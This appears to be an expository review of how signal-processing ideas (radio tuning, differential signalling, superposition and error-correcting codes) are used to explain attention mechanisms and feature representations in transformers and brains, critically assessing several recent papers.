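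The auditory cortex produced a clear 37 Hz response to the changes in loudness. If this response serves as a carrier for the pitch, a pitch that changes once a second should create sidebands at 36 and 38 Hz. Luo and colleagues analyzed the two sidebands together and found them at all nine rates. At most rates below 5 Hz, α was close to π, so the timing of the 37 Hz response followed the pitch, as in PM. Earlier experiments had found such phase tracking only for much slower changes, of about 0.1 Hz.

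At 5 and 8 Hz, the values of α were spread widely. Simulations of a roughly equal mixture of AM and PM produced a similar spread, so the researchers proposed that a second group of neurons also follows the pitch, by firing more or less strongly. Noise is another possible explanation. The lower sideband, which is needed to calculate α, was weak at the faster rates, and the values were also spread widely at 0.3 Hz, which the researchers attributed to interference at 37.3 Hz. The evidence for PM at slow rates is considerably stronger than the evidence for a change to mixed coding.

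MEG sums the activity of many neurons, so it can't show whether individual cells encode pitch in this way. It also doesn't show that any later brain area recovers the pitch from the timing, as a radio receiver would.

### Attention as a radio receiver

*Everything in its right place* (Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas, 2026) introduces a new kind of attention layer, which is the most thorough use of radio concepts for transformers so far. The layer treats each earlier token as a station and the current token as a receiver. Each station's carrier frequency depends on the token's age (how many tokens ago it appeared). The receiver has an "antenna", which favours stations whose content matches its query, and a "dial", which sets the frequency, and hence the age, that the receiver picks up best.

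The theory comes from the physics of synchronisation. An oscillator that receives a wave close to its own frequency can fall into step with it, or lock. For a receiver with many stations, the attention weight of token j works out as

a_j = K²G_j² / ((Kr)² + Δ_j²)

Here G_j measures how well the token's content matches the query. The detuning Δ_j is the difference between the dial's frequency and the token's. K is the strength of the coupling between stations and receiver, and r measures how strongly the receiver has locked. The formula plotted against Δ_j is the resonance curve of a tuned circuit. The weight is highest when Δ_j is 0 and falls to half its maximum when Δ_j equals Kr, so Kr sets the bandwidth.

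The value of r follows from the other quantities. A locked receiver's weights have to add up to 1, which is only possible if K exceeds a threshold:

K_c = 1 / √( Σ_j G_j² / Δ_j² )

When K is below the threshold K_c, the receiver is silent (r = 0), and the weights add up to K²/K_c², which is less than 1. For example, with K = 1 and a single token with G = 0.5, the receiver locks if |Δ| is smaller than 0.5, and the token's weight is then 1. At Δ = 1, the receiver is silent and the weight is 0.25. A second matching token at Δ = −1 would add another 0.25.

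Softmax attention differs because its weights always add up to 1. The radio theory therefore makes three predictions that don't follow from softmax attention. A receiver should produce little output when nothing matches its query, copies of a token should add up as long as the receiver is silent, and a token should lose influence once its detuning exceeds KG, the edge of the locking range.

Arola-Fernández and colleagues tested these predictions in small two-layer networks. To test abstention, they gave a network a list of key-value pairs and asked for the value of a key that was sometimes missing. Trained receivers locked when the key was present and stayed silent when it was absent. With eight times as many pairs as in training, the network was right 74% of the time, compared with 39% for a network with softmax attention.

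In the counting test, a network had to report how many times a token had appeared, up to 15. Training kept its receivers well below the threshold. The researchers then raised K and lowered the output strength by the same factor, which changes nothing while a receiver is silent but means that fewer copies are needed to reach the threshold. The network nearly always counted correctly below the new threshold and almost never above it. This is the best of the three tests because the theory predicts where an intervention should cause failure.

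The third task was induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. The researchers trained networks on sequences of 32 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 1,024. At every length, accuracy matched the fraction of answers inside the locking range. In four of the five training runs, the network could reach back about 50 tokens, and in the fifth it could reach back about 170. The theory explains this difference using the values each run learned.

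They also trained language models on simple children's stories. The table gives the models' perplexity at different context lengths. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better.

| Attention layer | 128 tokens (as in training) | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with rotary encoding | 6.93 | 15.6 | 46.4 | 79.9 |
| Radio | 6.99 | 7.00 | 7.65 | 9.42 |

The radio layer's advantage in long contexts is less impressive than it looks, because these contexts were unrelated stories joined together, and a model could do well by ignoring everything before the current story. Ordinary attention with a penalty for distance also extrapolated well. Other kinds of attention whose weights need not add up to 1 can also abstain or let copies accumulate, so these abilities, unlike the threshold, are not specific to the radio theory.

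The trained layer calculates the weights directly from the formula and contains no oscillating signals. When Arola-Fernández and colleagues simulated the oscillators using values from a trained language model, the results differed from the formula's by 10–20%. The formula is most accurate when a head is wide and the receiver can separate neighbouring frequencies, which many receivers in that model could not do.

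The predictions succeeded in networks that the researchers had built as receivers. Training could have ignored the silent state, so its use in counting is a finding about those networks, but it isn't evidence that ordinary transformers work like radios. A softmax head has no adjustable coupling or threshold, and with rotary encoding its scores are sums of cosines of distance, not resonance curves. Training could still produce weights that follow a resonance curve, and plotting the weights of trained heads against distance would show whether it does. The researchers leave open whether their results hold in large models, but testing a larger radio network would not settle the question for softmax attention.

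## Differential signalling and noise cancelling

A radio receiver separates a message from interference by frequency. Engineers can also remove interference of any frequency by sending a message along two wires and subtracting one wire's signal from the other's at the far end. Researchers have used this idea to explain the success of a new kind of attention layer and, more recently, to describe pairs of attention heads in ordinary language models.

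### Differential pairs

To send 3 volts over a differential pair, a transmitter puts 1.5 volts on one line and −1.5 volts on the other. If a nearby motor adds 10 volts to both, the lines carry 11.5 and 8.5 volts, and the receiver subtracts the second from the first to get 3. The 10 volts are common-mode noise, a disturbance that appears equally on both lines. *EELE 461/561*, a set of lecture notes from Montana State University, lists power-supply variation and crosstalk among the other sources of such noise.

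The method requires that the same disturbance reach both lines, that the lines respond to it equally, and that something at the end subtract one from the other. If the second line picks up only 9 of the 10 volts, it carries 7.5 volts, and the receiver gets 4 volts instead of 3. Hubing (2024), in *Propagation Modes and Electrical Balance*, gives the example of a circuit board where one copper track is wider than its partner, so the two carry unequal shares of the common-mode current.

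Engineers measure how well the cancellation works by the common-mode rejection ratio, the gain for the difference between the lines divided by the gain for what they share. With a ratio of 10,000, a shared disturbance of 10 volts affects the output only as much as a 1-millivolt difference between the lines.

The two lines don't need to carry opposite voltages. If the transmitter puts all 3 volts on one line and nothing on the other, the receiver computes 13 − 10 and still gets 3. Noise-cancelling headphones also use a second path that carries only noise. A microphone picks up the outside sound, and the speaker plays an inverted copy of it along with the music. In all these devices, cancellation depends on having two closely matched copies of the noise.

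The claim that a neural network uses differential signalling can be tested. If it does, a disturbance that reaches both paths should hardly affect the output, while the same disturbance on only one path should affect it a lot. Cutting either path should let the shared noise through.

### Opposed units

Brains and artificial networks contain many units that respond to opposite inputs, and these are easy to mistake for differential pairs. In the retina, ON cells fire when the light gets brighter and OFF cells fire when it gets darker. A firing rate can't be negative, so it takes two cells to signal changes in both directions. In simplified form, their responses to a change x in brightness are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtracting the second from the first gives x.

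Suppose the true change is 3 and a flickering lamp adds 1. The on cell responds with 4 and the off cell with 0. The difference is 4, which includes all of the flicker, because the flicker affects the two cells in opposite directions, as the signal does. But if something raises both firing rates by 1 after the cells have responded to a change of 3, the rates are 4 and 1, and the difference is still 3. Opposed units can therefore reject noise that enters after the signal has split, provided that a later cell subtracts one rate from the other.

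Many units in artificial networks, such as the detector of both bright and dark bars, add opposed inputs instead of subtracting one from the other. A disturbance that adds 1 to both inputs therefore raises the total by 2.

Some cells in the visual cortex are harder to classify. Franke and colleagues, in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, analysed recordings from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area. They trained networks to predict the neurons' responses and used these digital twins to search 1.2 million photographs for those predicted to excite each neuron most and least. Many neurons fired steadily at a blank screen and less for certain images. The least exciting images for such a neuron resembled one another, as did the most exciting ones. One feature therefore excites the neuron and another suppresses it. In simulated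 complex cells, by contrast, the least exciting images had nothing obvious in common.

For V4 neurons of this kind, an image's similarity to the neuron's best and worst images explained 23% of the variance in the predicted responses, compared with 4% for similarity to two random images. To a rough approximation, then, the neuron's response rises with similarity to its best image and falls with similarity to its worst, which amounts to a subtraction.

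The other two conditions lack such support. The preferred and non-preferred features seem unrelated, and nobody has identified a disturbance that affects both sides of the subtraction and cancels out. Contrast is a natural candidate, because raising it might strengthen both the excitation and the suppression. But Franke and colleagues equalised the contrast of the photographs in their search, so we can't tell from their results whether the neurons cancel it.

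The source of the suppression is also unknown. One reviewer, whose comments eLife published with the study, wrote that it is unclear what the inhibitory axes are and how they arise. Franke and colleagues suggest that the arrangement lets each neuron carry more information or that it is a selective form of gain control, neither of which requires noise cancelling.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

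The scores that an attention head gives to all positions make up its attention map. In *Differential Transformer* (2024), Tianzhu Ye, Li Dong and colleagues argued that ordinary transformers give too much attention to irrelevant text, which they called attention noise. They designed a head that computes two maps and subtracts one from the other:

( softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ · softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d) ) V

Here Q₁, K₁, Q₂ and K₂ hold two sets of queries and keys, and V holds the content to copy. Training adjusts λ, which starts at 0.2 in the first layer and closer to 0.8 in deeper layers. The design has half as many heads as an ordinary transformer, so the two have about the same number of parameters. The researchers compared the design to a differential amplifier and to noise-cancelling headphones.

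Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first map gives five positions the scores

0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1

If the second map is uniform, with 0.2 everywhere, the head subtracts 0.1 from each score and gets

0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0

Only the first position remains, as the noise-cancelling account predicts. A later step rescales the head's output, so it doesn't matter that the scores now add up to 0.5. But if the second map is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, the result is

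0.55, −0.05, 0, 0, 0

The head now subtracts some of the second position's content from its output. An ordinary head can't do this because the softmax never produces a negative score. The second position still affects the result, so the head has not cancelled it.

The design guarantees the subtraction, but not that noise will cancel. The two maps come from separately trained queries and keys, and nothing forces them to contain the same noise. Even identical maps would not cancel completely unless λ were 1. In the first example, the irrelevant positions reach zero because the second map gives them exactly twice as much attention as the first. Noise-cancelling headphones measure the noise with a microphone, but a language model learns only from its errors in predicting text, so any cancellation has to be learned during training.

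From fitted curves, Ye, Dong and colleagues estimated that a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 11 billion. In a retrieval test, they hid six sentences, each giving a number for a different city, in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asked for two of the numbers. A differential model with about 3 billion parameters was right 85% of the time, and a comparable ordinary model 55%. When the answer was at the end of the text, it received 40% of the attention in the differential model and 9% in the ordinary one. The design therefore directs more attention to relevant text, but these comparisons don't show whether it does so by cancelling noise that the two maps share.

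### Inside a differential model

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, looked directly for noise shared by the two attention maps in each head. The original model's weights were not available, so they trained their own 0.4-billion-parameter version. The maps were very similar overall but agreed much less on the 5% of tokens with the highest scores. This is good evidence for the noise-cancelling account, because subtracting such maps should remove attention to unimportant tokens and leave attention to the important ones.

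The scores after subtraction fit the account less well. If the unimportant parts cancelled, most of these scores would be close to zero. Instead, in all but the lowest layers, fewer scores were near zero than in an ordinary transformer, and attention was more spread out. A substantial fraction of tokens had negative scores, as in the second example above.

Some of these negative scores look useful. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In a test of this type, the differential model gave the wrong name a negative score, while an ordinary model gave it a high positive one. A negative score lets the head subtract a wrong answer from its output instead of just ignoring it.

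Kong and colleagues proposed three reasons for the design's success that don't depend on noise:

1. Negative scores let a head express more than positive scores alone.
2. The heads duplicate one another less. An ordinary transformer with half as many heads, each twice as wide, did not show this benefit, so the smaller number of heads can't explain it.
3. Training goes more smoothly. Much of this advantage disappeared when λ was not learnable, even though the model still subtracted one map from the other.

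The third result is hard to explain by noise cancelling alone, since fixing λ leaves the cancelling mechanism in place. However, the replica was small and gained little from the design, averaging 42.9% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. Its internal workings may differ from those of larger models, which benefited more.

The researchers also devised a way to adapt existing models, called DEX. It keeps a head's single attention map and changes the head's output O to

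O′ = O − λ f(O)

where f is a learned projection. There is no second map, and so no second copy of the noise to subtract. After brief training, DEX raised a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 60.2% to 64.2% on the eleven benchmarks. The best of six other training methods reached 61.9% with the same data. Two benchmarks account for about nine-tenths of DEX's improvement, so it is less general than the average suggests. DEX also raised accuracy in a retrieval test from 66.9% to 78.3%.

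If f is linear, adjusting the matrix that already converts each head's output would have the same effect, so DEX does not let the head compute anything new. Any benefit would then have to come from easier training, as in the third explanation. DEX subtracts, as a differential amplifier does, but it does not meet the conditions for rejecting common-mode noise.

### Averaging, adding and other reasons to subtract

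*Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) also improves on ordinary attention, but starts from nearly the opposite idea. It draws on antenna diversity, in which a radio receiver combines signals from several antennas because the signals rarely all fade at once. The model's attention heads compute several sets of scores and average them before the softmax.

Averaging and subtracting reduce different kinds of noise. If two measurements of the number 3 come out as 4 and 2, their average is correct. If a shared disturbance makes both come out as 4, the average is also 4. Subtraction removes a shared disturbance but increases independent noise, because it adds λ² times the variance of the second map's noise to the variance of the first map's noise.

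Kobyzev and colleagues trained three models with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 128 billion tokens. Across eight benchmarks, the ordinary transformer averaged 47.2%, the differential one 47.6% and the integral one 48.9%. The integral model used integral attention in only the upper half of its layers, and using it in every layer gave 48.2%.

They also found that 41% of the differential model's scores for the token that marks the beginning of a text were negative. Ordinary transformers give this token much attention, although it carries no meaning. Kobyzev and colleagues cite several studies in which models performed worse without such tokens. If that attention serves a purpose, removing it as noise could make a model worse. In their smaller models, the differential design spread attention more widely than the ordinary one, which supports the finding by Kong and colleagues.

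*NDT* (Ghoshal, Buckchash and colleagues, 2026), short for Non-Differential Transformer, adds the maps instead of subtracting them. Its metaphor is multiplexing, which means sending several messages over one channel. The best version correctly classified 85.6% of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 84.2% for a differential transformer and 84.0% for an ordinary one. On three other datasets, its largest gains over the differential design were 1 percentage point or less. These gains are modest and limited to sentiment classification, and picking the best of twelve versions probably inflates them. Versions with two maps that allowed negative weights did about as well, at 85.2% and 85.3%, so the sign of the weights seems to have mattered little.

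Explanations differ even among designs that subtract. Liu, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers*, worked with spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. They treat attention as a low-pass filter and present subtraction as a form of edge detection that restores high frequencies. They compare it to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points in seven networks. But the new layer also summarises the image in a few averaged queries before comparing positions, so the subtraction may not account for all of the improvement.

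A differential amplifier rejects what its inputs share and amplifies the difference between them. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to predict a weakness in differential attention, which multiplies one attention map by λ and subtracts it from another. Suppose λ is 0.8 and a small change to an image moves both maps by one unit. The result moves by 0.2 if the maps move in the same direction, but by 1.8 if they move in opposite directions. An attacker can search for image changes that move the maps in opposite directions.

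Takahashi and colleagues tested this in image networks. Attacks on differential networks succeeded about as often as attacks on ordinary ones, or more often, and the gaps were largest on data with few categories. The two maps also responded in opposite directions more often. These results supported a prediction from the mathematics of subtraction that most users of the noise-cancelling metaphor would not have expected.

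Networks with more differential layers resisted small attacks better, though not large ones. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to noise cancelling that accumulates from layer to layer, and offer a proof that differential networks overtake ordinary ones at a certain depth. In the proof, this is the depth D at which a^D equals b^D, where a and b are the two networks' average amplification per layer. For positive a and b, the two powers are equal only if a equals b, and then they are equal at every depth. The experiments therefore show an effect of depth that this theory does not explain.

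In January 2026, some of the original designers revised both the design and the argument for it in *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which mainly emphasizes a limitation of the softmax. An ordinary head's scores must add up to 1, so the head always has to copy something. If the content vectors are unrelated and have size 1, the output's size ranges from 1, when all the attention goes to one token, down to 1/√n, when it is spread evenly over n tokens. For 8,192 tokens, the minimum is about 0.011.

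A differential head can reduce its output as far as zero by making its two maps alike and λ close to 1, so that relevant and irrelevant content both cancel. The silent receivers in the radio design have the same freedom through a different mechanism. According to Ye and colleagues, lowering the minimum to zero was particularly important because it makes training more stable and helps eliminate attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb a head's unneeded attention. They also note that other recent designs lower the minimum without a second map, for example by adding a constant to the softmax's denominator.

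The new version removes the rescaling of each head's output, which could magnify a weak output about 90 times and made training unstable. It also computes a separate λ for each token and head. In experiments that were still running, its loss after a trillion training tokens was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's, with fewer sudden jumps during training.

One test of the redesign supports the engineering comparison. Subtracting one head from another worked well only when both had the same keys and values. With different keys and values, training became unstable and the loss rose. Like two unmatched wires, heads that copy different content have little in common for subtraction to cancel.

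Subtraction, averaging and addition have therefore each beaten ordinary attention in at least one experiment, but their explanations make incompatible assumptions about the noise. Better benchmark scores can't show which explanation is right. The metaphors explain how the researchers arrived at their designs and may also suggest useful measurements, as the comparison of the two maps did. A more direct test of noise cancelling would follow the engineer's procedure by inserting irrelevant text that draws attention in both maps, then text that draws it in only one, and comparing the effects on the output.

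### Opposed heads in ordinary language models

Ye and colleagues also noted that an ordinary transformer could learn the subtraction without any new design. Two heads with the same keys and values would need output matrices that are exact negatives of each other. They assumed that training would rarely produce this solution because two sets of weights would have to match precisely.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, found pairs of heads that come fairly close. They connected a speech encoder to an ordinary language model and trained only a small network between them, which turns each tenth of a second of sound into a vector that the language model can read like a token. The language model then writes the transcript. A spoken word usually covers several vectors, so a head that locates one word has many candidate positions. The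 noise in this study is attention to the wrong parts of the speech, not background sound.

The researchers studied three language models: Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 2-2B and Ministral 3-3B. In each, they found the head that mattered most for recognition by preventing one head at a time from attending to the speech and measuring the rise in the loss. They paired it with the head in the same layer whose output pointed most nearly in the opposite direction. They accepted a pair only if both heads gave at least half their attention to the speech and the second head was far more opposed to the first than any other head in the layer. Each model had one such pair, which stayed the same when they retrained the connecting network twice.

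Because the researchers selected the pairs for opposite outputs, the opposition itself is not a discovery. But they did not require the two heads to have the same keys and values, and in all three models they did. Both heads therefore read the same content v_j at each position j, and their combined output from the speech is

Σ_j ( a_j W₁ + b_j W₂ ) v_j

where a_j and b_j are the two heads' attention scores and W₁ and W₂ are their output matrices. If W₂v_j were exactly −λW₁v_j, this would become

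W₁ Σ_j ( a_j − λ b_j ) v_j

which is the subtraction in the Differential Transformer. The best-fitting λ was between 0.73 and 0.94, depending on the model.

The approximation is rather rough. Exactly opposite vectors have a cosine of −1, but the median cosine here was about −0.73 in Llama, −0.67 in Gemma and −0.78 in Ministral. At those values, even the best multiple of the first head's vector leaves 38% to 56% of the second's squared length unexplained. An engineer would call such a pair poorly matched, although it's impressive that training on text produced it.

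The table shows how much of the attention to speech fell on the word the model had just written, and how blocking the heads' attention to speech affected transcription. The ranges cover three training runs. Error rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

| | Llama | Gemma | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the previous word, first head alone | 52–57% | 74–76% | 78–80% |
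| Attention on the previous word, pair | 64–67% | 80–81% | 80–81% |
| Word errors, nothing blocked | 3.3–3.6% | 3.8–4.0% | 3.0–3.4% |
| Word errors, first head blocked | 45–56% | 58–149% | 5.1–13.8% |
| Word errors, both heads blocked | 3.8–7.2% | 15–39% | 3.3–4.2% |

The measure of attention for the pair counts only positive scores, so subtracting almost any broad map from a narrower one will raise it. In the example with five positions, subtraction raises the first position's share from 60% to 100%. Subtracting the maps of other heads in the same layer would show whether the second head's effect is special.

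Blocking the first head ruined transcription in Llama and Gemma, but blocking the second head as well repaired much of the damage. If the two heads had separate functions, blocking both should usually be worse than blocking one. Fedorchenko and Alumäe conclude that the heads act as a unit, and that blocking one leaves the other's output uncancelled.

Blocking the second head alone left the error rate unchanged in Gemma and Ministral, although a differential pair should also fail when only its second path is cut, because nothing then cancels the noise in the first. The formula may explain why. In the example with five positions and a uniform second map, removing the second map leaves 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, which still favours the right position. Removing the first leaves −0.1 at every position, so the pair subtracts the content of the speech from the residual stream. The damage from blocking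 the first head may therefore come mostly from this sign reversal rather than from noise.

The experiments show that the two heads oppose each other. It is much less certain that their sharper attention helps recognition, since Llama and Ministral transcribed speech almost as well with both heads blocked. Fedorchenko and Alumäe accept this and use the sharpening to describe how the pair attends to speech. Opposed heads can also have other functions. Copy-suppression heads, for example, lower the scores of words that other heads would otherwise copy.

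The evidence is weakest in Ministral, where blocking the first head did far less damage and the pair's attention was barely sharper than the first head's alone. Ministral's two heads come closest to being exact opposites, so the subtraction formula fits them best. But subtraction achieves the least there because the first head already gave nearly 80% of its attention to the previous word, which left little for the second head to cancel.

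## Interference and error correction

A differential pair can cancel noise only because its second wire carries a copy of the noise. Error correction doesn't need such a copy, because the valid signals are specified in advance and the receiver replaces a disturbed signal with the valid one it most resembles. Some researchers think language models must do something similar, because they store so many features that the features interfere with one another.

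### A channel with limited room

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues developed the idea of the residual stream as a communication channel. Each attention head works with a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can avoid interfering with each other by writing to different parts. Whatever a head writes stays there until another component deletes it by adding its negative.

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and they have to communicate through it with just as many neurons in the later layers. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth.

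For an engineer, bandwidth is the range of frequencies that a channel carries. By the sampling theorem, about 2BT numbers determine a signal with a bandwidth of B hertz that lasts T seconds, so counting dimensions is a fair equivalent. Channel capacity, the number of bits that a channel can carry reliably, is harder to transfer. For a channel with random Gaussian noise, Shannon's formula gives

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per number

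where P is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, each number carries 2 bits. Elhage and colleagues calculated no such capacity. They would first have had to decide what counts as noise, because a trained network normally produces the same activations every time it receives the same input.

The channel picture explains why some components might specialise in clearing space. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they may remove what they detect. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and write the negative of what they read. These components could also have other functions, such as deleting information only in certain contexts. Nobody used the channel picture to predict how many such components a model should have.

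### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When the features were usually present, the networks gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, networks with a ReLU at the output kept more features than they had dimensions. Networks without the ReLU never did this. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it means the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular.

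With five features and two dimensions, the directions formed a regular pentagon, 72° apart. To read out a feature, the network projects the activation onto that feature's direction. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, the five readouts are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The last four numbers are interference, the spurious signal that one feature produces when the network reads out another. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout before the ReLU makes the other two zero as well, leaving 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0. Larger weights can then restore the 0.69 to 1.

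The method fails badly when the wrong two features occur together. If the first and third are active, the readouts are

0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50

After the same subtraction and ReLU, only the second feature has a nonzero value, although it was not active in the input. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning few features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the networks computed absolute values for more features than they had neurons. This showed that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, but the experiment tested only one simple operation in small networks.

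Engineers had already studied a similar problem under the name of compressed sensing. They take fewer measurements of a signal than it has unknown values, and can still reconstruct it because most of the values are zero. To recover n values of which at most k are not zero, they need a number of measurements of the order of

k · log(n/k)

For 20 nonzero values out of a million, this comes to about 216, multiplied by a constant that depends on the method.

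In the analogy between compressed sensing and a neural network, the measurements correspond to the activation and the measuring scheme to the feature directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* also lists differences between the two. Compressed sensing reconstructs the signal by solving an optimisation problem, while the toy network has only a single layer to do so. The network also learns its own measuring scheme and may ignore unimportant features.

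The network's method is weaker than compressed sensing, so a limit on compressed sensing also applies to the network. In the toy model, each feature is active with a fixed probability, so the number of active features grows with the total. The maximum number of features is then proportional to the number of dimensions. If each feature is active once in 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 145 features per dimension, up to a constant factor. The theorem doesn't show how close a trained language model comes to this limit.

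### The size of the interference

We can estimate the interference by assuming that the feature directions are random. The overlap between two random directions in d dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If k features are active, their overlaps with some other feature add up like independent errors, so the interference is about

√(k/d)

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate. It gives 0.14 for 20 active features in 1,000 dimensions, compared with a readout of about 1 for an active feature.

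If interference has a standard deviation of 0.14, a threshold of 0.5 is about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, and an absent feature exceeds it about once in 5,000 cases. But if the model stores a million features, that produces about 200 false alarms when only 20 features are present. Reducing the expected number of false alarms to one would take about 1,800 dimensions.

Training can improve on random directions. In the toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, which removes the interference between them.

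A layer needs more dimensions to combine features than to read them out. Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a single layer needs to tell, for every pair of features, whether both are active. For 20 active features out of a million, their formulas give between about 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions. The lower figure applies when the threshold is well chosen and the network must get every pair right on almost every input. The higher figure applies when the average number of errors must be close to zero and the threshold is halfway between the correct values.

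These two standards differ because errors cluster. A single feature with unusually strong interference causes errors in many of its pairs at once, so a few bad inputs can raise the average considerably. The formulas become exact only for very large numbers of features. They also give each of the 500 billion pairs its own output unit, which is more units than any real network could have.

### Error-correcting codes

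One of the simplest error-correcting codes repeats every bit three times. The sender transmits 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. If noise turns 000 into 010, the receiver takes the majority and restores 000. When each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If two of the three bits flip, the receiver changes the third to match them and recovers the wrong value.

The code works because only two of the eight possible triples are valid. It uses three times as many bits, and the receiver must choose between the two valid triples. An amplifier can't correct errors because it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

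Correcting errors after every link in a long chain works better than correcting them only at the end. Suppose a message passes through ten links, and each link flips 10% of the bits. A single bit arrives wrong 45% of the time. Sending three copies of the bit and taking the majority at the end reduces this to 42%, while taking the majority after every link reduces it to 22%. If a neural network corrects errors at all, this is the reason to expect it to do so between layers.

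Sparsity leaves spare capacity even though superposition, unlike repetition, packs information more tightly. Specifying which 20 of a million features are active takes about 338 bits, which 1,000 dimensions could hold at about a third of a bit each. Most points in the space are not close to any sum of 20 feature directions, so in principle a network could replace a disturbed activation with the nearest valid one.

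Communications engineers use this principle in sparse superposition codes, where the message selects a few vectors from a large random collection and the transmitter sends their sum. Li and colleagues base part of their analysis on results about these codes. The same mathematics describes a network's stored vector almost unchanged, as long as the feature directions are random. Decoding is the harder part, because a network has only a layer or two in which to do it and fewer neurons than features.

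### Correction between layers

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) showed how a network could do this decoding. Its networks imitate logic circuits, with features that are either 0 or 1. The basic operation is AND, which one neuron can compute as ReLU(a + b − 1).

Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random set of features, so that it fires when at least two of them are active. This avoids giving every pair of features its own neuron, which would take far too many neurons. To check whether a pair is active, they average the outputs of all the neurons whose sets contain both features. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons, but averaging keeps the resulting error small.

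The next layer receives this error as part of its input and can make it larger. For example, combining a feature with itself should leave it unchanged, but the neuron computes ReLU(2x − 1). Starting from 0.95 instead of 1, successive layers produce

0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20, 0

The error doubles at every step until the feature disappears. Hänni and colleagues warn that simply stacking their layers could make the error grow exponentially in this way.

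Their remedy is to insert correction layers, which bring the values back towards 0 or 1. For a single feature, two neurons are enough:

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

This is exactly 0 for any x below 0.25 and exactly 1 for any x above 0.75. Like the majority vote in the repetition code, it corrects small errors but can turn a large error into the wrong valid value.

A network with more features than neurons doesn't have two neurons for each feature, so the correction also has to take place in superposition, which creates some additional interference. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer can still reduce the interference by a large factor if the incoming interference is at most about 1/√d and there are at most about d^1.5 features (about 32,000 for d = 1,000 neurons), ignoring logarithmic factors. A network that alternates computing layers with correction layers can then imitate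 very deep circuits.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) shows where the exponent 1.5 comes from. With F features and a fixed number of them active, a correction layer tolerates an incoming error of about d^(1/4)/√F. A computing layer leaves an error of about 1/√d. The two are equal when F is d^1.5. When F is larger, this kind of correction layer receives more error than it can remove.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, designed networks that remove the error completely between steps, again for features that are 0 or 1. The number of features can then grow almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons, n. They also proved that the limit for any design is of the order of n²/log n, because the weights have to specify which features each operation combines, and a layer that connects n neurons to n others has only n² weights.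 A network can store far more features than it can compute with. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, the total that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n.

All these constructions assume that features are binary and that few are active at once. Hänni and colleagues accept that real features may take many values and that some may be active most of the time. For example, rounding the number of characters in a line to 0 or 1 would lose the information. The results also hold only for sufficiently large networks, and they involve factors that the researchers did not calculate.

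Hänni and colleagues prove that correction layers are sufficient to keep errors under control, but not that every network needs them. A calculation of only two or three layers may finish before the errors matter. For long calculations in superposition, some form of correction seems very likely, but researchers have to look for it in trained models.

### Activation plateaus

A network that corrects errors should be insensitive to small disturbances. In a 2024 interim report, Stefan Heimersheim described tests of this in GPT-2 Small that rotated an activation from an early layer towards random directions without changing its length. The model's output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40°. This flat region, which researchers call an activation plateau, did not appear when the starting point was a random vector instead of an activation from real text.

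The report also found that turning an activation towards an activation from another text changed the output more than turning it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this second result, because the choice of baseline may explain much of the difference. A reader commented that both results could occur without superposition, in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus weak evidence for error correction.

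### Pure directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) devised a more specific test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. If a model corrects errors feature by feature, a disturbance along a single feature's direction should look like a real signal and get through. A disturbance of the same size spread over two features should look more like interference, so the model should suppress it for longer.

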